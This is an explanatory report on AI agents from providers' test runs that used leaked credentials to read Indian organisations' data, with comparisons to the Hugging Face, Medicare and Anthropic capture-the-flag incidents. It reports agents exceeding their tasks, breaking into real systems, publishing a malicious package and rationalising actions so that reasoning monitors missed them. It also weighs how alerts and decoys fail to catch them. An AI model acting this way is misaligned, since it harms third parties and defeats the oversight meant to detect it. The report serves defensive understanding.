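Nobody can read two million lines a day, so the company needs software to pick out the suspicious ones. One method, behavioural analytics, learns how each account usually behaves and flags anything unusual. It should work better on non-human identities than on people, because people's routines vary more. An employee may log in from a hotel, or work until midnight before a deadline. The program that copies the distributor's orders into its accounts starts at one in the morning, runs on one server, reads about 400 new orders and stops. If an agent used that program's key from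 another address at two in the afternoon to read invoices from 2019, the address, the hour and the type of record would all be unusual.

Some programs are less regular. A busy website uses its key to read all sorts of records at all hours, so a few dozen more reads hardly change the pattern. Programmers also change what their programs do, and each change looks suspicious until the monitoring software has learned the new pattern. More seriously, if agents had been using the distributor's key every week while the software was learning, it would have treated their visits as normal.

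For a program that runs on one server, a much simpler rule may be enough: alert the administrator if anyone uses the program's key from another address. This would probably have caught an agent in the disclosed cases, because the agent presumably ran on computers that the AI provider controlled. Like a firewall's list of allowed addresses, the rule is hard to maintain when addresses change often, as they do in the cloud. The administrator may switch it off or widen it to accept all of the cloud provider's addresses. AI companies rent computers from the same few large cloud providers as other companies, so an agent's address could have been in that wider range.

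Alerts on volume have a similar trade-off. The distributor's rule in the earlier example fired when one key read more than 500 invoices in an hour. It would have caught an agent that read 3,000 invoices, but not one that read 50. A limit of 40 would have caught both, but it would also have flagged the month-end report and every employee who exported a customer's history. We don't know how many records the agents in the disclosed cases read, so we can't say whether a sensible limit would have caught them.

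Somebody also has to read the alert in time. In the criminal campaign, the attackers needed a few hours from entry to damage, so an alert sent at 2 a.m. and read at 9 a.m. may be useless. In the disclosed cases, an alert read the next morning would have been too late to protect the records, but the organisation would still have detected the access and could have cancelled the key before another agent used it.

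### How many of the alerts would be real?

Suppose that the online shop buys software that checks each of its two million authenticated reads a day, meaning reads that come with a valid key. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The software wrongly flags only 0.1% of the legitimate reads, but that still produces about 2,000 false alerts a day. One day an agent with a working key reads 50 records, and the software flags 80% of those reads, which adds 40 real alerts. The shop's staff now have 2,040 alerts to check, and about 2% of them are real.

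If each alert takes five minutes to check, that one day's alerts would take 170 hours, which is more than 21 people could finish in an eight-hour shift. A shop of this size might have one person who checks ten alerts a day between other jobs. If she picks them at random, she has about an 18% chance of opening at least one of the 40 real ones, and she would still have to recognise it as real.

The 2% also applies only to the day of the intrusion. If the shop has one such day a year, the software produces about 730,000 false alerts and 40 real ones that year, or one real alert in about 18,000. An employee who has closed several thousand false alerts in a row will probably close the next one quickly.

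Catching more of the agent's reads would hardly help, because nearly all the alerts come from the legitimate reads. Reducing the false alerts helps a great deal, even if the software then misses most of what the agent does:

| Legitimate reads flagged | Agent's reads flagged | False alerts that day | Real alerts that day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
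| 0.1% | 100% | 2,000 | 50 | 2.4% |
| 0.001% | 30% | 20 | 15 | 43% |

With the settings in the last row, one person could check every alert in about three hours.

The example slightly understates what real products can do, because they can combine related alerts. If the software grouped all the alerts for one key and one address into a single case, the agent's 40 alerts would become one case showing that an unknown address had read 40 unusual records. The 2,000 false alerts might shrink to 100 cases. Only about 1% of the cases would then be real, a smaller share than before, but one person could review all 101 in a long day, and the real case would look stranger than most of the others.

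CERT-In evidently knows about this problem. In its May blueprint, it recommends tuning detection rules, ranking alerts by priority and reviewing their quality, but it doesn't suggest how many false alerts are too many.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks like a real key but opens nothing of value. No program uses it, and any attempt to use it triggers an alert. Free online services will generate a decoy cloud key and email the owner if anyone uses it, so a small company can plant one without buying software or logging any reads.

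The shop's programs could make two million legitimate reads a day without setting off the decoy. The decoy would still produce occasional false alerts, for instance when a new employee tidying up old settings tried every key to see which still worked. But if there were two false alerts a year and an intruder tried the decoy once, one alert in three would be real, compared with one in 18,000 for the software that checks reads.

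The best place for a decoy is probably next to the real key, in a file that is supposed to be private. If a badly configured tool copied the whole file onto the public website, the decoy would go with it. The company would learn of the leak as soon as somebody tried the decoy, even if it didn't know that the website contained any keys. It could then cancel the real key.

A decoy that the company puts in a public repository is less informative. Criminals constantly search public code for keys, and researchers who test the keys they find, as Demir and colleagues did, would also set off a decoy. The owner would learn only that somebody searches the internet for keys, not that anyone had entered the company's systems.

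The main weakness of a decoy key is that the intruder may never try it. An agent that finds one real key and one decoy, and tries them in random order until one works, will try the decoy first half the time. With three decoys, the chance of trying a decoy first rises to 75%. Repeated visits, which CERT-In observed, also make detection more likely. If agents visited a file with one real key and one decoy five times and chose independently each time, the chance that they would try the real key first on every visit is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. However, copies of the same model would probably choose alike, so the true chance is higher. An agent may also be able to tell from the surrounding code which key the live system uses, and some search tools already recognise common types of decoy and skip them.

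Where the agent got in through a permissive cloud role and needed no key, the company could have put a decoy key in a file in the open folder. The decoy would have raised an alert only if the agent tried to use the key, not if it just read the file.

### Threat hunting

A threat hunter guesses what an intruder might have done and looks for evidence of it. At the distributor, the hunter might guess that somebody is using a leaked key. The hunter would list every key that has ever appeared in public code, find every address from which each key was used, and cross out those of the company and its suppliers. If an agent had used a key, the address of the agent's provider would remain on the list.

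Threat hunting could reveal an intruder whom every automatic rule had missed, because the hunter can ask a supplier whether an address is theirs. But a company that doesn't log reads has very little to search, and old logs may have been deleted. If the distributor kept its logs for 180 days, the record of a January visit would have been gone by August. Hunting also takes a skilled person several days, so most companies do it only occasionally, if at all.

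CERT-In found the criminal campaign by hunting, so the method can work on agents, but CERT-In doesn't report finding any of the disclosed cases that way. This isn't very surprising, because the agents under test left their traces mainly in their providers' records and perhaps in the logs of the organisations they entered, and CERT-In can't normally search either.

A company can also test with little effort whether it would notice such an intruder. With her manager's permission, an employee takes the database key home, reads 50 old invoices from her own laptop, and waits to see whether anyone contacts her about it. In the blueprint, CERT-In recommends "detection testing", simulated attacks on cloud systems, and a "telemetry gap assessment", which means looking for systems that don't record what happens on them. An organisation that had done a thorough assessment would have discovered that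 it wasn't logging reads.

### What had CERT-In already recommended?

According to experts cited by Business Standard, the October advisory calls for tighter cybersecurity controls. The repeat attacks and reused credentials that CERT-In found are good reasons for two such controls. An organisation that discovers one intrusion should replace every credential the intruder could have seen and look for other intrusions.

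CERT-In had given a good deal of monitoring advice before then. In September 2025 it published a list of basic measures for small firms, CERT-In's *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls for Micro, Small, and Medium Enterprises (MSMEs)* (2025), which contains 45 recommendations. The May 2026 blueprint is longer and applies to organisations in general. The two compare as follows on the controls that might have revealed the access:

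| Control | Basic controls for small firms, September 2025 | Blueprint, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning code for keys | Not included | "Secrets management", without details |
| Logging | On all key systems, with logs kept for at least 180 days | Central logging, including cloud systems and APIs |
| Watching software accounts | Not included, though firms should watch the actions of privileged users | Service account governance, identity monitoring and behavioural analytics |
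| Alerts on unusual activity | Monitoring for suspicious behaviour and attempts at unauthorised access | Anomaly detection, including suspicious API activity |
| Decoy credentials | Not included | Not among the technical or monitoring measures |
| Threat hunting | Not included | Included |

CERT-In's advisory on frontier models, issued on 26 April 2026, asked organisations for real-time monitoring and logging, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co's briefing *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026). Dhanam's *AI cyber threat alert* adds that organisations were to check their logs more often and set their systems to flag unusual activity patterns. The detailed logs were partly for forensic analysis after an attack, as Lokmat Times' *CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven cyber threats amid ‘Mythos’ concerns* explains. CERT-In also urged companies to adopt "zero trust", in which a system trusts no request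 until it has checked it, according to Zee Business. In principle this applies to an agent with a valid key, but only if the system checks something besides the key.

Mondaq's *CERT-In issues advisory for all industries to safeguard business operations* describes a 2025 advisory in which CERT-In told companies to watch for failed logins, configuration changes, connections from new devices and other suspicious behaviour. An agent with a valid key might not have caused any failed logins or changed any settings, but an alert for new devices could have caught it.

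Perhaps the most relevant advice came from the National Informatics Centre, the government body that provides computing services to departments. Its *Special Advisory for Independence Day* (2026), issued in August, warns of attacks by politically motivated hackers around the holiday. It recommends learning the normal daily volume and type of network traffic, auditing data access frequently and using real-time alerts to catch attempts to take data out of the network. Anyone who followed this advice would have had to log reads, because an organisation can't audit data access without recording it.

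By 15 October, official bodies had recommended logs, alerts on unusual activity, checks on service accounts and threat hunting. This doesn't show that the affected organisations ignored the advice. CERT-In gave no dates for the intrusions, and one in March 2026 would have come before the April advisory and the blueprint. The basic controls for small firms existed by then, but they don't cover keys in public code, and CERT-In doesn't report how many of the affected organisations were small.

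### Why might organisations not have followed the advice?

Organisations could follow much of the advice and still miss an agent. CERT-In asked small firms for "comprehensive logging on all key ICT systems". An administrator who turned on her cloud provider's logging service with its default settings might reasonably think she had done this, but the defaults often leave out reads of data. An instruction to log every read of personal data, and to send an alert when an access key is used from a new IP address, would have been harder to misunderstand.

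Several of the basic controls protect against intruders who guess passwords, but they don't stop an agent that already has valid credentials. For example, CERT-In sensibly tells small firms to choose passwords of at least 8 to 12 characters and to lock an account after three to five failed logins.

Much of the 2026 guidance concentrates on software flaws. According to Zee Business, CERT-In wanted organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours under the April advisory. The May blueprint sets out a table of deadlines, from 12 hours for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting in an important or internet-facing system to five days for other serious flaws. The table has no row for leaked keys. They might count as a "critical externally exposed vulnerability", which has a one-day deadline, but an administrator who finds a key in an old repository could easily miss that. The focus on software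 flaws made sense in the spring, when the news was that AI models could find unknown ones.

The blueprint is also broad. Its chapters on principles, governance, technical controls, monitoring, patching, incident response and testing contain 71 numbered areas, each with several suggested measures. "Secrets management", the measure closest to what went wrong in the disclosed cases, is one of six items in the row on application security. CERT-In asks organisations to set priorities according to their own risks, but an organisation that doesn't know it has published a key has no reason to put leaked keys near the top.

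Organisations also have more than the blueprint to read. According to PIB, CERT-In issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories in 2025, which is almost 2,000 documents, or more than five a day. Not all of them concern every organisation, but someone has to look at them to find out which do.

The guidance is also not binding. JSA describes the blueprint as guidance rather than regulation, and Khaitan & Co write that the April advisory lacks the statutory force of CERT-In's 2022 directions. But both firms expect regulators to use such documents as benchmarks, and Verma (2026), in *Frontier AI and Cyber Risk*, thinks the April advisory may shape what later counts as reasonable security practice. Even so, a company with a small budget may pay first for what the law plainly requires.

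Small firms may also employ nobody who could understand an alert. Dhanam notes that they often lack advanced security resources. In April, CERT-In advised them to use managed security services, which are outside companies that monitor many customers' systems. CyberPeace's *India Raises the Alarm* lists this advice alongside keeping system logs. Such a service is probably the only realistic option for a firm with ten employees, but it works only if the contract covers the right systems. A service that monitors only the firm's laptops and firewall won't detect a stranger reading its cloud database with a valid key.

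Evidence on how well Indian organisations monitor their systems is thin. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), a legal guide, cites a survey in which nearly 73% of organisations did not know whether anyone had ever attacked them, and 57% lacked "cyberhygiene" practices. The first figure is consistent with poor monitoring, but a careful company might also answer that it doesn't know, because nobody can rule out an attack that left no trace. The guide describes the sample only as "organisations across India", without giving its size. Security vendors also pay for many surveys of this kind, and alarming results help them sell their products, so the 73% figure means little without knowing who paid for this one.

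The official figures measure CERT-In's activity, not how well organisations monitor their own systems. PIB reports that CERT-In handled more than 2.9 million incidents in 2025, or about 8,000 a day. At that rate its staff can't have looked closely at more than a small fraction of them, so organisations have to do most of their own monitoring. PIB also reports that 1,427 organisations have joined Cyber Swachhta Kendra, the government's botnet-cleaning centre. CERT-In recommends the centre to small firms because it warns them of malware infections. Those warnings would not have helped in the disclosed cases if, as seems likely, the agents installed nothing.

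CERT-In also suggests that small firms have an approved auditor check the 15 basic controls at least once a year. PIB counts 231 approved auditing organisations. If only 100,000 of India's tens of millions of small firms followed this suggestion, each auditor would have to do more than 430 of these audits a year, on top of its work for larger clients. A firm could also pass the audit with its database key still in a public repository, because none of the 45 recommendations includes checking public repositories for keys.

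## Why did AI companies find the intrusions first, and did victims elsewhere do better?

AI companies found the intrusions first because they had a full record of what their agents did, while the organisations had at best a few lines in a log. Even so, in most of the foreign cases with published dates, the companies took almost two months or longer to find the access. Most victims outside India did no better than the Indian ones. Hugging Face did much better, but the agents there did far more than read records.

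### What can the provider see?

When an AI company tests an agent, it normally saves a transcript containing the task, every command the agent ran, the results, and the reasoning the model wrote between commands. Suppose the agent that read the invented distributor's invoices had been asked to compile a list of wholesale prices. The distributor's log would show a valid key and 3,000 invoices, while the transcript would show the request for prices, the old file where the agent found the key, and perhaps a sentence about whether it was allowed to use the key. Anyone reading the transcript could see that nobody had asked the agent to enter the distributor's database.

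Agents can be frank in these records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent describing itself as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". Hugging Face's own logs would not have contained such a statement.

Transcripts can also be easier to search than a victim's logs. If an agent is supposed to be offline, any public internet address in its transcript is suspicious. The distributor can't use this rule, because its database receives requests from the internet all day. The provider can also search old transcripts once it knows what to look for, whereas the distributor may have deleted its logs after 180 days.

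The Indian cases may have been harder to find than this suggests. CERT-In says the providers were running their models on the internet, so an internet address in a transcript didn't necessarily mean anything was wrong. A person or another AI model had to judge whether each visit was part of the task.

Whoever runs the agent has this advantage, and in the criminal campaign that was the criminals, who had no reason to tell their victims. A model company might have had some of the records if the criminals' tools sent requests to its models, but CERT-In doesn't report which models the tools used.

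### What did Anthropic find?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. These six runs affected three organisations, because Claude attacked the same company in four of the runs.

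All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a mock computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company whose test environment Anthropic was using.

In the four runs against one company, Claude couldn't reach its mock target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly by reading credentials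 from an exposed debug page, which programmers use to find faults.

Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The whole process took four days, but the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had the test logs, but nobody had read them for most of the three months or more before the organisations were notified. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

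Anthropic's quick first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it found the incident in a set of runs with internet access that the first search had overlooked.

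Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others "of similar or worse severity". That wording does not rule out milder cases. It is unclear how Anthropic would have classed an agent that used a leaked key to read a few invoices and then went back to its task.

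### What did OpenAI find?

OpenAI's review of its models' activity is much larger and was still under way in early October. It began after the Hugging Face breach, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The records come to about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. The invented online shop, at one gigabyte of read logs a day, would take about 137,000 years to produce that much.

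Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* describes how OpenAI reviews its records month by month. After a broad search, AI models narrow down the results in three passes, and human investigators look at the remaining cases. The work uses about 7,000 specialised chips and costs over half a million dollars a day, so a month of it would cost more than $15 million. Few of the organisations that agents entered could pay for anything similar, even if they had the records.

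By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It notifies an organisation if a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or made its services less available, and it prefers to send a notice when in doubt. One category of notice covers "agent spam", which means agents posting on other people's websites. OpenAI states that a notice doesn't mean that a model read private information or compromised a system, so the number of organisations notified is not a count of break-ins.

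Another of OpenAI's categories is the use of exposed credentials, which is how agents got into some of the Indian systems. OpenAI had already reported a few such cases in July. The resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI was one of CERT-In's sources, because leaked keys are common enough that any company's agents could have come across them.

After the first month, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach, but it expected to send more notices, some about events from months earlier. It had said the review could take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

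### What can a provider's review miss?

A provider can have plenty of evidence and fail to act on it. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent post on a message board and get onto the internet without permission. The agents had improvised the board by leaving files in a shared system for installing software. On 4 July, their activity brought that system down, and OpenAI's security staff opened an incident the next day. OpenAI writes that the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI repaired the system and restarted the tests. Within days the agents were online again and had begun attacking Hugging Face.

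OpenAI was also a victim. From 13 July, agents attacked its internal research network and eventually gained administrator access to a group of its servers. An alert about unusual use of credentials led to an investigation on 19 July, six days after the attacks began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in a separate run, another model found key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. Some of the criminals' victims in India had a similar problem after an incomplete clean-up.

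The written reasoning in a transcript can also mislead readers. In the booby-trapped package case, Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely took this at face value. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing, and regretted making such strong claims about what the model believed. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents tested but would have missed this one, because they relied on the model's account that nothing was real.

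The commands in a transcript are more reliable than the agent's explanations of them. A record that an agent sent a key to a database and received 200 rows is good evidence of access, but the agent's stated reason is weaker evidence of why it did so. This also matters for the Indian cases, because the public account of what the agents did rests largely on the providers' records.

A provider also has to decide whom to tell. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding site that anyone can edit. OpenAI learned of this but did not announce it, and researchers eventually published the story. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports OpenAI's explanation that the case was similar to ones it had already shared. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had treated Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it through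 its normal process, but saw the wiki as another example of misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), which it had already described in its research.

That would be a poor way to decide whether to tell a database's owner about an intrusion, even if it may be a reasonable way to decide what to publish. An agent that quietly reads a distributor's invoices does less damage than the attack on Hugging Face did, so a provider could treat the case as a research finding. The providers in the Indian cases did come forward, whether or not Indian law required them to.

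Third parties can sometimes find agents, but only where the agents leave public traces. Researchers found close to 30 agent edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, according to Fortune (2026). They also linked agents to Vanderbilt University, whose public statistics page showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news page. The requests had left one user's access key in a public log. An agent that reads a private database and posts nothing leaves no such traces for researchers to follow.

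### Who noticed first elsewhere?

The table compares the Indian cases with the foreign ones. Times run from the first known access.

| Affected party | Who noticed first | How | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own security team | Detected and stopped the activity on its systems | Six days at most |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, as far as is known | Review of old test and training runs | Up to 54 days; the agency saw the notice on day 84 |
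| Three organisations in Anthropic's July report | Anthropic, in at least two cases | Review of old test runs | About three to four months for the earliest |
| Indian organisations | AI model providers | Internal reviews | Not published |

Hugging Face is the clearest example of a victim that noticed. On 10 July, an agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet, checked that they worked and shared them with other agents. The next day, agents used previously unknown software flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 12 July they had administrator-level control of several groups of servers and were collecting more credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun to reconstruct it with the help of AI models when OpenAI got in touch.

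Hugging Face had worked out that the intruder was an AI agent, which most victims could not expect to do. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The worst of the attack fell on a weekend, since 11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has improved its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a member of staff in minutes, "any day of the week". This suggests that an earlier alert went out and nobody read it right away, though the change may just be a precaution.

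Hugging Face presumably has more security expertise than the average distributor, but it also had much more to notice. The agents ran commands on dozens of servers, took over one of them completely and copied credentials in four regions, none of which an agent does when it reads records with a valid key.

In its own review of the same incident, OpenAI found that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In two of the accounts, they only read data. These two are the closest known match to the Indian cases. OpenAI said that it would notify the services' owners, but it doesn't report that any of them had noticed. If the agents had only used leaked credentials to read data on Hugging Face too, Hugging Face's security team might well have missed them.

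The Australian case went much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

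OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, but it didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, and then used an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and didn't inform the prime minister's office until nine days after the email. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded it had handled its response badly. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach.

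Services Australia seems to have missed the intrusion, although the released documents don't say so outright. Its staff treated the email as a tip about a possible flaw and spent days checking whether the flaw existed, which would be odd if they already knew that somebody had used it. The agency has a round-the-clock security operations centre. The agent had also made the server execute instructions, which is abnormal and should have been easier to spot than a read with a valid key.

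In Anthropic's July cases, the two organisations it had reached had not detected the access. Anthropic says elsewhere in the same post that none of the affected organisations had, but it was still trying to contact the third. The company that shared a name with the mock target had four runs in which to notice something. Anthropic's later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records there. If this company was one of the two Anthropic had reached, victims can apparently miss even bulk downloads and deletions.

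PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour. By then the package had run on the 15 systems and Claude had the security company's credentials, which removing the package did not revoke.

The moderators of DseWiki also noticed the agents. They began deleting the agents' pages in June, according to Fortune (2026), and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page. The agents were easy to notice because about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and anyone using the public wiki could see the unwanted pages.

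### Is the Indian result unusual?

Victims of ordinary intrusions also often learn of them from someone else. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by the Google-owned security company Mandiant on intrusions it investigated in 2024, found that 57% of victims first learned of the intrusion from outside their organisation. Intruders had been present for a median of 11 days before discovery. The median was 10 days when victims found the intruder themselves, 26 days when an outside party such as the police or a security company told them, and five days when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note.

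These figures come from more than 450,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations, not from a random sample of companies. They leave out small intrusions that organisations dealt with themselves and intrusions that nobody discovered. Mandiant also sells help with detecting and investigating intrusions, so it benefits if companies worry about missing them. The figures are global and may have changed since 2024, so they are only a rough guide to India in 2026.

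CERT-In's group can't be compared fairly with Mandiant's figures, because it contains only cases that a provider found and reported, while Mandiant's figures include victims who discovered an intruder themselves. If five Indian organisations were affected and each had a 57% chance of hearing from an outsider first, the chance that all five would is 0.57⁵, or about 6%. That makes the Indian result look somewhat unusual, but the calculation doesn't account for how the cases were selected.

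A ransom note or stolen data offered for sale can reveal an ordinary break-in, but a test normally produces neither, so the company running the test may be the only outsider who could tell the victim.

Time to discovery is also hard to compare. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia, more than three times Mandiant's median for intrusions reported by outsiders. But Mandiant measures how long an intruder was present, and the Medicare agent seems to have finished in about an hour. Victims have a new chance each day to notice a criminal who stays for three weeks, but after an agent leaves they have only their own logs to search.

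The foreign cases that AI companies found in their own reviews are a better comparison, although they have the same selection problem as the Indian ones. At least two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing, and apparently neither had Services Australia. The Indian organisations' failure to detect the intrusions is therefore not unusual for this kind of case, and it gives little reason to think that they are worse at detection than Australian ones.

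OpenAI's notices could provide a much better test, because they cover over 100 organisations and follow a stated rule. If OpenAI published how many recipients in each category had already noticed the agent, researchers could compare the Indian organisations with others that had leaked a credential. The September update, as Zahn reports it, does not include these numbers.

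## How did Indian security practitioners and the press respond?

Practitioners mostly called for tighter control of AI agents, although the organisations in the disclosed cases did not run the agents that entered their systems. Press reports agreed on the main facts but worded them very differently, and Business Standard changed CERT-In's claim about detection. No AI company or affected organisation appears to have responded publicly by early December 2026.

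### What did the practitioners recommend?

Business Standard published reactions from four practitioners on the evening of 16 October, less than a day after CERT-In issued the advisory. All four work for companies that sell security or digital services. The newspaper doesn't report that any of them had examined the affected systems, so they were presumably relying on the advisory.

Rajesh Chhabra, general manager for India and Asia at the cybersecurity firm Acronis, said the agents' access to business applications, customer databases and cloud systems made the intrusion "invisible to any security measures". He said a leaked credential or an unnecessary permission lets an intruder reach information without setting off an alarm.

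He is right about firewalls, malware scanners and counts of failed logins. But "any" is too strong, because an alert for keys used from unfamiliar addresses would have had a good chance of catching the agent. Another counterexample is the alert that led OpenAI to the agents on its own research network in July, although it came six days late and those agents were doing much more than reading records.

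A company that took Chhabra literally might decide that paying for read logs was pointless, since nothing could reveal such an intruder anyway.

Business Standard also reports that the experts generally think companies lack full visibility of their networks despite having introduced the most advanced technology. The advisory doesn't support the claim about technology, because CERT-In doesn't report which security tools the affected organisations had. Some may have had very few.

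Ganesh Iyer, managing director for India and South Asia at the cybersecurity firm Trellix, gave the advice that best fits the disclosed cases. He said that businesses buying AI-powered defences should demand proof that the product can detect misuse of valid credentials and track activity across systems in real time.

A buyer could get this evidence by having an employee use a valid key from an unfamiliar computer several times while the product is running. A product that misses half of all such misuse would pass a test of three trials one time in eight, but a test of ten trials only about one time in a thousand. The buyer should also count false alerts, because a product that flags every request would pass every trial. Iyer's company, Trellix, presumably hopes to sell such products, but this test would expose a bad product from Trellix as readily as one from a competitor.

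However, software can't find an agent that left no record. Real-time tracking also matters more against the criminals, who needed only a few hours, than in the disclosed cases, where even an alert read a week later would have been an improvement.

Sunil Sharma, managing director and vice-president of India sales at Sophos, a British cybersecurity firm, recommended giving every AI agent an identity of its own and "least-privilege access". In other words, each agent should have its own account, with only the permissions its work requires.

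Giving agents their own accounts is sensible for a company that runs agents, but no Indian organisation could have given an account to an agent it had never heard of. An outside agent that uses the distributor's key has the same identity as the program that normally uses that key.

The rest of Sharma's advice is more useful for these cases. He recommended securing credentials, keeping logs, monitoring continuously and watching non-human identities as well as human ones. He also wanted companies to rehearse responding to a 2 a.m. incident, which would help against fast-moving criminals but would have made no difference in the disclosed cases, because nobody knew there was an incident. His advice to isolate testing from production applies best to the AI companies, whose tests reached other people's live systems.

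Atul Arya, founder and chief executive of the digital transformation services company Blackstraw, would let agents act freely on low-risk tasks that are easy to undo. He said companies must have a person approve "anything consequential or irreversible" before an agent does it.

Again, the affected organisations couldn't have done this, because the agents were working for someone else. The AI companies could have, but Arya's rule might not have stopped the agents. Reading an invoice leaves nothing to undo and may not look consequential, so whoever wrote an agent's rules could easily class it as low-risk. A better rule for these cases would require approval before an agent uses any credential it did not receive for its task.

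Such approvals need not take much staff time. One-minute approvals, one for each of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed, would have taken 2,350 hours, or a little over a year of work for one employee. They would have taken longer if agents had asked several times per run, and the delays might have spoiled some tests.

In their Business Standard quotes, none of the four mentions searching public code for the company's own keys and cancelling any that turn up, though Sharma may have meant to include this in securing credentials. One cynical explanation is that free tools can do the search, which leaves less to sell. Another possible explanation is that reporters who ask about AI agents tend to get answers about them.

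### Did anyone independent comment?

The most pointed criticism of CERT-In seems to have come from The Hindu, in an analysis headlined "India's cyber systems are facing a reckoning driven by AI agents". Deshmukh (2026), in *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚*, linked to this analysis and appears to have rendered it in Japanese. (Deshmukh is a translator who lives in Pune, and her title means that unauthorised access by AI agents has come to light in India, following Australia.)

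In this version, the writer objects that CERT-In did not name the models or their developers, or say where the attacks came from. The writer wants CERT-In to identify the companies responsible for every reported intrusion, and the IT ministry to investigate and then draw up suitable policy. None of the four practitioners asked for any of this in the quotations Business Standard printed.

The analysis also raises the question of whether anybody told the affected organisations afterwards. If an AI company reported an intrusion only in a private email to one government agency, the organisation might have no way to learn that an agent had read its records.

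The answer would also help show whether CERT-In questioned the organisations or inferred from their silence that they had noticed nothing. If nobody has told the organisations, some of the leaked keys may still work.

The analysis goes too far in two places. It criticises CERT-In for not explaining whether agents had accessed Indian citizens' personal information. CERT-In does state that the records included personal data, although it doesn't specify whose. The analysis also treats the Indian cases as similar to the Medicare breach in Australia, where an agent worked around an obstacle. In both countries the agents exceeded their tasks, but the Medicare agent ran commands on a server, which is easier to spot than reading records with a valid key.

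On 16 November, a month after the advisory, the Washington think tank CSIS published *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026). The article presents the response by the Indian and US governments as an early test of whether they can manage the risks of frontier AI together. This makes most sense if the providers are American, which they may well be, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported similar incidents elsewhere. CERT-In has not given the providers' nationality. Goswamy also describes the disclosure as India's first cyber incident "carried out by an AI agent rather than a human", but CERT-In reported several incidents, and in the criminal campaign people chose to launch the attacks.

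Other independent comment on the advisory is hard to find. There appears to be none from the Data Security Council of India (an industry body), Indian academics, digital rights groups, or security chiefs at Indian companies that don't sell security. The security chiefs' views would have been especially useful, because they know whether their own companies log reads and whether anyone looks at the alerts overnight.

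### Which part of the story came first?

Most of the first reports appeared on 16 October. Four newspapers provided only two independent accounts because they printed news agency stories. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) is a story by the Press Trust of India (PTI), which also supplied The New Indian Express. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, and The Straits Times ran the same Reuters story under the same headline.

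The table compares where five accounts placed the failure to detect the agents and where they placed the criminals.

| Account | Subject of the headline | Failure to detect | Criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in The Straits Times | "Rogue" agents that broke into live systems | One word in the first sentence, then the sixth paragraph | Seventh paragraph |
| PTI, in The New Indian Express | Agents' access to confidential data | Summary under the headline, then the fifth paragraph | First sentence |
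| Hindustan Times | Two kinds of AI attacker | Not in the headline or summary | Headline and summary |
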